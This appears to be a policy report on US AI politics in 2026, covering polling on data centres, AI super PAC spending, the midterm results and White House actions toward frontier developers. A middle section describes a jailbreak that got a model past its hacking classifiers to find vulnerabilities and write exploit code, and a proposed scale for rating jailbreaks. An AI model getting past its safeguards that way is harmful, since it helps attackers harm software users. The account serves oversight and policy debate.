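Opinion about data centres divides more clearly by party, perhaps because the subject overlaps with older disagreements about the environment. Pew surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said data centres were mostly bad for the environment. For home energy costs, the figures were 44% and 33%. Few people in either party thought data centres were good for the environment or energy costs, and many Republicans were unsure or saw no effect.

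In a Heatmap News poll cited by Penta Group, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans backed a national moratorium on building data centres, though Republicans can oppose data centres for reasons other than AI safety. The parties differ more on jobs. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Neither question measures support for testing frontier models, but politicians may combine these issues in one message, which could lead voters who dislike data centres to support safety rules as well.

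### Do voters follow their leaders?

Political scientists call it cue-taking when voters adopt the positions of politicians they trust, or reject those of politicians they dislike. In the standard account, John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), most people have no settled opinion on most policies. They pick up arguments from politicians and the news, and those who follow politics closely pick up more. People tend to resist an argument if they recognise that it conflicts with their loyalties. When a pollster asks a question, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

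In Zaller's theory, attentive voters of both parties tend to support a policy when leaders of both parties support it. When the leaders disagree, attentive voters divide by party first, because they know which side their party is on. Voters who pay little attention may show no partisan gap for years.

*How new issues become polarized*, which used case studies and a survey of legislators, found broad early support in both parties for AI policy, including controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to the lack of established partisan cues and settled coalitions. Voters also had little reason to connect AI with one party. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and voters trusted neither party to handle AI.

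Research on climate change suggests how voters could come to divide by party over AI safety. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula combined nearly 200 polls from 1986 to 2014 into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism. They used automated analysis of news coverage to track what each party's politicians were telling the public. Scepticism, including among Republicans, was associated with these party messages, especially those from Democrats. To test for causation, they also ran a survey experiment on party messages with 3,000 Americans recruited online. They argue that Republicans turned against climate science partly in reaction to prominent Democrats who championed it.

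If the same thing happens with AI, Democratic support could do more to put Republicans off safety rules than Trump's attacks on those rules. Republican voters can tell from Bernie Sanders's sponsorship which side a ban on superintelligence belongs to, even if they have never heard the case against it. Ma and Miles (2025) found a comparable reaction in two experiments on a hypothetical trade agreement, which respondents supported significantly less when they learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

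The influence of party cues on voters has limits. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking* reviews studies by Lenz and by Hill and Huber in which citizens changed their positions to match their party's politicians. But it cites Mullinix, who found that people did not blindly follow party cues on tax and education, and Agadjanian, who found weaker effects when politicians within a party disagreed. Republican politicians now disagree about AI, with Trump calling its risks a hoax while Josh Hawley and others ask for regulation.

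Few experiments have tested whether voters follow party leaders on AI policy. An ideal one would describe the same safety rule to everyone but randomly vary whether they were told that Trump, Hawley or leading Democrats supported it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes fairly close. It told some respondents about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones, then measured support for regulation and for an immediate halt to powerful AI. In one sample of 1,477 people, who on average rated the Republican Party far more highly than the Democratic Party, about 41% favoured a halt. But the experiment linked the parties to campaign misconduct, so it tests how partisans react to cheating by their own side more than whether they follow its leaders on policy.

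The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that favours regulation, found in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content, so the comparison can't show how much the speakers themselves influenced voters.

The June poll by the AI Policy Institute hints that party cues affect support for AI testing. Democrats were 12 points more supportive than Republicans of the drug-style review, which the question attributed only to unnamed "officials". When a question mentioned that White House officials were considering a formal safety review, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. When another said the federal government was already working with companies on national-security tests, Republicans were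 more supportive than Democrats, at 65% to 56%. Democrats may have supported testing less when they associated it with the Trump administration. But the questions also differed in other ways, and Democrats were still 12 points more supportive on one that mentioned "leaders in the executive branch".

### How firm are these opinions?

Many respondents knew little about the subjects of the surveys. A quarter of the adults in Pew's data-centre survey had heard nothing at all about data centres. Gallup (2026) found that 68% of adults considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, but Gallup did not test what they knew.

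Voters also gave AI little weight. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, yet only 6% named AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some may have answered the extinction question without much thought. Others may see the danger as distant, or doubt that their vote can affect it.

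The wording of a poll question can change the results by more than the gap between the parties. In early March 2026, Gallup found that about 71% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49% opposed in a survey conducted between mid-February and mid-March, but 30% were neutral, whereas almost everyone in the Gallup poll took a side. Answers also depend on which alternatives a poll offers. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the same ban to mandatory safeguards.

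Some sponsors also have an interest in the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, commissioned a poll in which 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). This poll would be weak evidence alone, but its result is close to the figures from the University of Maryland and Gallup. A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 also found that eight in ten preferred careful AI development to a race with countries such as China (Balara, 2025). The polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. Pew recruits its panel by randomly selecting home addresses, while the AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join and weighted the answers to resemble the electorate.

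The polls' timing is a more serious limitation, because all the party comparisons here predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's "hoax" posts in September. Several polls showed respondents the main objections to regulation, such as red tape and lost innovation, and support for regulation held up. But reading a sentence of criticism in a survey is a milder test than months of advertising and speeches by politicians voters already trust.

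## What part did AI play in the 2026 US elections?

AI was a visible but secondary issue in the 2026 US elections. Two rival political networks spent more than $110 million on congressional races, and on 3 November voters in dozens of towns approved limits on data centres. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, many after campaigning against the technology industry. But voters ranked other concerns higher, above all the economy, and hardly any of these contests were about the safety of frontier models.

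### The rival spending groups

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Their model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 campaigning against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and other politicians could conclude that it was risky to oppose the industry.

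Leading the Future brought this approach to AI in August 2025. By its own account, it raised $125 million in the second half of that year (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The network has one arm for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. It also has a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

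The network backed candidates in both parties who wanted one national framework for AI instead of different laws in each state. In practice, that framework would preempt state laws, so candidates who defended strict state laws were potential targets. Leading the Future said it wanted "strong and smart guardrails", but its critics expected a weak federal law that would replace stronger state ones.

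Public First supported candidates who wanted more government oversight of AI. Two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. One of its organisations, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's money reached election campaigns. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *i built a nonpartisan tracker for ai pac spending*, noted that the company's $20 million gift to Public First Action was legally restricted to education and public awareness, and that Public First had not disclosed who paid for its super PACs' spending. Even a restricted gift can help a campaign indirectly by freeing other donors' money for election spending.

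Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of election filings.

Public First, which wanted stricter AI rules, may have outspent its opponent, Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report, said that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. Both sums were much smaller than the $166 million that Fairshake spent or the more than $445 million from Elon Musk.

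Both networks concentrated on the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, although Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores's campaign for the House came closest to a direct test of AI safety as an election issue. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's AI transparency law. He called for independent safety tests of frontier models and emergency plans that might include a kill switch. He ran in the Democratic primary for a wealthy Manhattan seat that the party almost always wins.

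Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by the time of the vote. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gave these figures for the main outside spenders:

| Spender | Amount | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $8 million | Against Bores |
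| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | At least $10 million | For Micah Lasher |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | More than $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | $2.5 million | For Bores |

On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by about 34% to 39%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Groups that favoured regulation spent more than twice as much on Bores as the AI industry's Leading the Future spent against him, though the two sides were roughly equal once Bloomberg's money is included. Lasher also had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman for whom he had once worked,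 so he could have won without any help from the AI industry.

Some advocates of regulation think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race. He argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash then carried Bores close to victory.

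The betting odds partly support him. On Kalshi, a prediction market, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. But Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained at the expense of the other candidates. The attacks may have helped make him the main challenger without reducing Lasher's chance of winning. Much of the money supporting Bores also arrived late, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity.

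Voters who wanted AI regulated could also choose Lasher, the winner, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies that had shown an interest in the seat. Leading the Future helped to defeat a prominent critic but did not gain an ally on regulation.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the contest. Many OpenAI employees objected to its role in the race, and Brockman withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

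### The results of November 2026

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 45, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reported these totals on 25 November, when three House races were still open. A few days earlier, CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reported the same Senate figure and 258 House seats.

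Voters in ten states also decided local questions about data centres. They approved 44 restrictions, and only one community voted against one, according to Rosebud Consulting research reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 40 results out of 41 in favour of limits. Trackers differed over the number of measures but agreed that the only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

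Only some of the successful data center measures were bans or halts to construction, although some reports described them all that way. Many capped a project's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which excludes the largest AI facilities but allows smaller ones. A measure in Maine imposed a 180-day pause. Others were outright bans, and about three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard supported one, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

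The best-known figure about AI's influence comes from NBC's exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other outlets said this total of 56% referred to AI and data centres together. If the question covered both, the poll can't show how many voters were thinking about AI itself.

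### Why a record of wins proves little

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, while 10 of the 17 that Public First supported won. These results are weak evidence of which group's money worked better, because each group chose its own races.

A group that supports six candidates who each already have a 95% chance of winning will see all six win about 74% of the time, even if its spending has no effect. Leading the Future backed many candidates who were already likely to win. In the spring, it spent money on front-runners for Republican Senate nominations in Louisiana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

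American Mission's riskier bets went badly. It and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Two Republican House candidates whom American Mission supported with more than $500,000, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost.

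Those defeats don't prove that the industry's money hurt the candidates it backed. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Public First also supported several Republicans who lost, and did better with Democrats. In competitive races, a candidate's party seems to have predicted the result better than which AI group paid for advertisements. A fairer test of the spending would compare candidates who received the money with those who didn't but had similar opponents, districts and poll ratings.

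A winning candidate may also disappoint the donors. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Campaign spending can still get a group a hearing with a lawmaker who disagrees with it, and that may be almost all the group needs if it mainly wants to stop or weaken bills.

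### What a vote on a data centre measures

Opposition to data centres is widespread, but most of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their own community, including 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

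Canvassers heard similar complaints. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people kept raising utility bills and data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Many Black activists see data centres as part of a long fight over who has to live near polluting industry. These are serious reasons to limit construction, but someone with these concerns may have no opinion on whether the government should test frontier models.

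Someone who fears a dangerous model has little reason to think that a 25-megawatt limit in one Ohio suburb will stop one from being built, since the developer can build elsewhere.

Many voters' views on data centres are linked to their views on AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), an analysis of the network's exit polls, found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Data centres are among the few visible parts of the AI industry, and local ballots let people act on a general dislike of the industry. The votes are therefore some evidence of hostility to AI companies, but weak evidence of support for any particular safety rule.

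The measures also came from places where someone had already organised against a project, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of them. The near-unanimous results could therefore exaggerate national opposition. NBC's exit poll is a better guide, and it still found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community.

### A swing against the president's party

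The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 Republicans also faced voters who were angry about high prices and the war with Iran, and concerned about corruption. Many people who voted for Democrats also opposed data centres, but would have voted Democratic anyway.

The 56% figure does not show how much AI mattered compared with other issues, because a voter could call prices, corruption and data centres all "crucial" in the same survey. In June, few voters had named AI among their most important issues. Concern may have grown after the attack on Hugging Face in July, but the June question and the exit poll question are too different to measure any increase.

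The survey researchers writing for The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That is better evidence of an effect on voting than a simple comparison, but the influence could run in the other direction. Democratic candidates attacked data centres during the autumn, and some of their supporters may have adopted the position from them.

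One House race in New Jersey shows how AI could affect a close result. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican, won the state's 2nd district by 17 points in 2024. He supported a large AI data centre there, then backed away as residents protested, and lost by three points in 2026. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* links his defeat to the data centre.

The margin in Van Drew's district moved by 20 points. The national margin in the House vote moved about 17 points towards the Democrats, so an average swing would have left him roughly level with his opponent. Local anger about the data centre could plausibly have decided the seat, but only because the national swing had already made the race close.

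Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also lost after changing sides on data centres. He had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, then announced that it would stop issuing new permits. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat him, said the pause existed in name only. Voters may have doubted that he had changed his mind, or they may simply have been voting against Republicans.

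The evidence from primaries, where parties do not compete against each other, is mixed. In Utah, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a proposed data centre a central issue in her Republican primary against Representative Blake Moore. Moore, who did not directly oppose the project, won.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans. In The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, the investment analyst Aidan Yao called the elections more a referendum on AI than on Trump. Wiblin's ranking is only a judgement, but it fits the exit polls better than Yao's view.

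Politicians may act on the stronger interpretation anyway. Carson described the appeal of AI safety as a litmus test for 2028. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's promise to "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Leading the Future said it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigners for regulation launched in June 2026, said it would oppose candidates the AI industry supports.

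## How can the White House direct frontier developers without a new law?

The November elections changed who will write federal law from January 2027, but the White House was already acting without new laws. During 2026 it relied on powers that earlier Congresses had given to executive agencies, and on companies' reluctance to refuse the officials who held those powers. In June, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days. Most of the administration's other measures were formally voluntary.

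### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after he dropped a planned signing. Accounts differ on how much his staff changed the order in between. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, called the signed order a scaled-back version of the one he had rejected. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both could be right if the main cuts were made before that draft. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the 90-day review period to an "original draft".

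The full text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about cybersecurity. It introduces the "covered frontier model", a model whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, sets that threshold after consulting other officials. The tests behind the decision are classified. The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, is only consulted.

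The process is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom it and officials choose together. The public release comes later, so the government may see a model long before ordinary customers do.

Agencies have firmer duties. They had 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military and civilian computer systems. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the classified tests and the voluntary framework. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

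The order's licensing clause is narrower than Washington Technology's description suggested. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. An agency could therefore still require licences where another law allowed it, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

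Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a named product now needs an export licence. Such a notice takes effect immediately and does not require a public rule. Under long-standing regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's licence requirement therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according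 to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The letter gave no evidence for this risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard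 to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported the company's own tests, in which several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also write the same exploit code. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence did little to prevent it from having this particular ability.

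The company also argued that the bypass had reached only a buffer zone of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many such requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and a weak jailbreak gets past the block only on some harmless requests. Anthropic knew of no "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities in Fable 5.

The government could still reasonably have worried that someone would extend the technique. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its classifiers, and three days after the launch it was hard to know whether anyone could. Anthropic also ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane, and Anthropic says researchers at the US testing centre agreed that its safeguards were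 extremely strong.

The events before the letter are less clear. In an October interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). If he is right, the letter followed a failed request. Anthropic did not mention such a request in either of its two public accounts.

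On 18 June, House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had first asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model, whether unrestricted models had similar abilities, and who would decide whether to restore access and on what criteria.

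### Old export law, new use

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identified two provisions behind the letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

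Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for this concern, but it found little precedent for how Lutnick used his powers. A 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered a model's trained parameters, which someone could copy and take away, but not the model itself.

Remote access was a bigger legal problem. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised businesses that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor its source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. Lutnick had also used a regulation concerned with particular countries to require licences for every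 foreign national.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Such cases are difficult, partly because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on public comment and court review of agency decisions. Courts also often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so they may never fully hear a challenge to a control that lasts 18 days.

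Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to look for software that automatically sent requests to either model, since an employee abroad might be using one without knowing it. Some European lawmakers described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

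### The terms of release

On 26 June, Lutnick let what he called "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and had found the safeguards adequate. The partners comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model.

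Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who used the model, because it had a list of the organisations with access to Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

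Anthropic described its side in more detail. It promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government tests. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier would make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

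The settlement was conditional, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the June order had not required any approval.

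One practical gap was that the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easy the technique is to find.

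If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Developers benefit from low scores, so outsiders would need to check any scale that developers write themselves. Even so, such a scale would give officials and companies specific points to debate.

### A request to OpenAI

The government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed without a formal order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced that it had shown the model to the government and would first release it to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks, but Sam Altman wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

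| Model | What the government used | Who had access during the restriction | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Licence requirement for all foreign nationals | No customers | Controls lifted on 30 June; public access from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | The same licence requirement | No customers until 26 June, then more than 100 listed US organisations | Controls lifted on 30 June; still limited to selected partners |
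| GPT-5.6 | A request | A small group of partners known to the government | OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks |

Jawboning is government pressure on a private company through threats or requests, without a binding legal order. The request to OpenAI may be an example. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models and may have feared the same treatment. But it may also have thought a gradual release was sensible. Anthropic had voluntarily limited an earlier Mythos model to selected users in the spring. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company agreed with a request or was afraid to refuse it.

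American courts offer limited protection against jawboning. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech they dislike. A developer would therefore need evidence that officials used coercion and were trying to suppress speech. A request to delay a model because of its hacking abilities might not meet that standard. A company that wants government contracts also has little reason to sue.

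The two cases also help show whether the administration was punishing a political opponent. Anthropic had quarrelled with Trump's advisers for more than a year, while OpenAI's president was a major donor to Trump. Yet both companies had to limit their models within the same month, which counts against simple favouritism. Anthropic did get the harsher treatment, a legal order backed by criminal penalties. That could reflect hostility, but it could also be because Fable 5 was already on the market with a known jailbreak, whereas OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6.

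### The White House Accord and the task forces

The administration next sought a promise from the whole industry, and on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own.

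Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Kupor, whom Trump chose to run the federal personnel office, is a former partner in Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's investment firm. Ferguson became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025.

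Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The leaders also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

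Clayton will run a working group on the Accord with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, while Michael builds a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. According to a White House account, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders still warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. Companies have no general federal duty to report such incidents, but officials have told them to expect consequences if they don't, a combination also seen in the events of June.

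The Justice Department could provide some of those consequences. It set up its own task force in a 13 October memorandum and announced it on 5 November. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, lead it, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). They will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. They will also take over the work of a group that the attorney general created in January to fight state AI laws in court.

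The memorandum also lets the task force ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI case, and again before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review noted that this does not seem to give the task force a veto, but could slow investigations. It also gives companies' lawyers another place to argue their case, closer to the department's political leadership. The arrangement could help the department avoid inconsistent prosecutions, but it could also make it easier to protect a favoured company or pursue an unpopular one.

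### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, is also investigating frontier developers. On 30 September, an official confirmed an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, connects the inquiry to the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios reported in September that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure probably didn't prompt it.

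The FTC could give the Accord more force than its text does. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the commission has used it for years against companies that broke their published privacy promises. A developer that publicly promised outside audits and then avoided them could plausibly face a similar case.

Cato reports that the commission also intends to treat ideological bias as a possible deceptive practice. The commission could then investigate a developer both for losing control of its models and for the political opinions in their output. This adds to Cato's worry that officials could use safety powers to punish speech.

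### Speed and limits on power

Michael made the government's position explicit in his October interview, which The Information published as *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and said the government had many other tools, including prosecution by the Justice Department. He also ruled out talks on Anthropic's return to the Pentagon, which had excluded the company after a dispute over military use.

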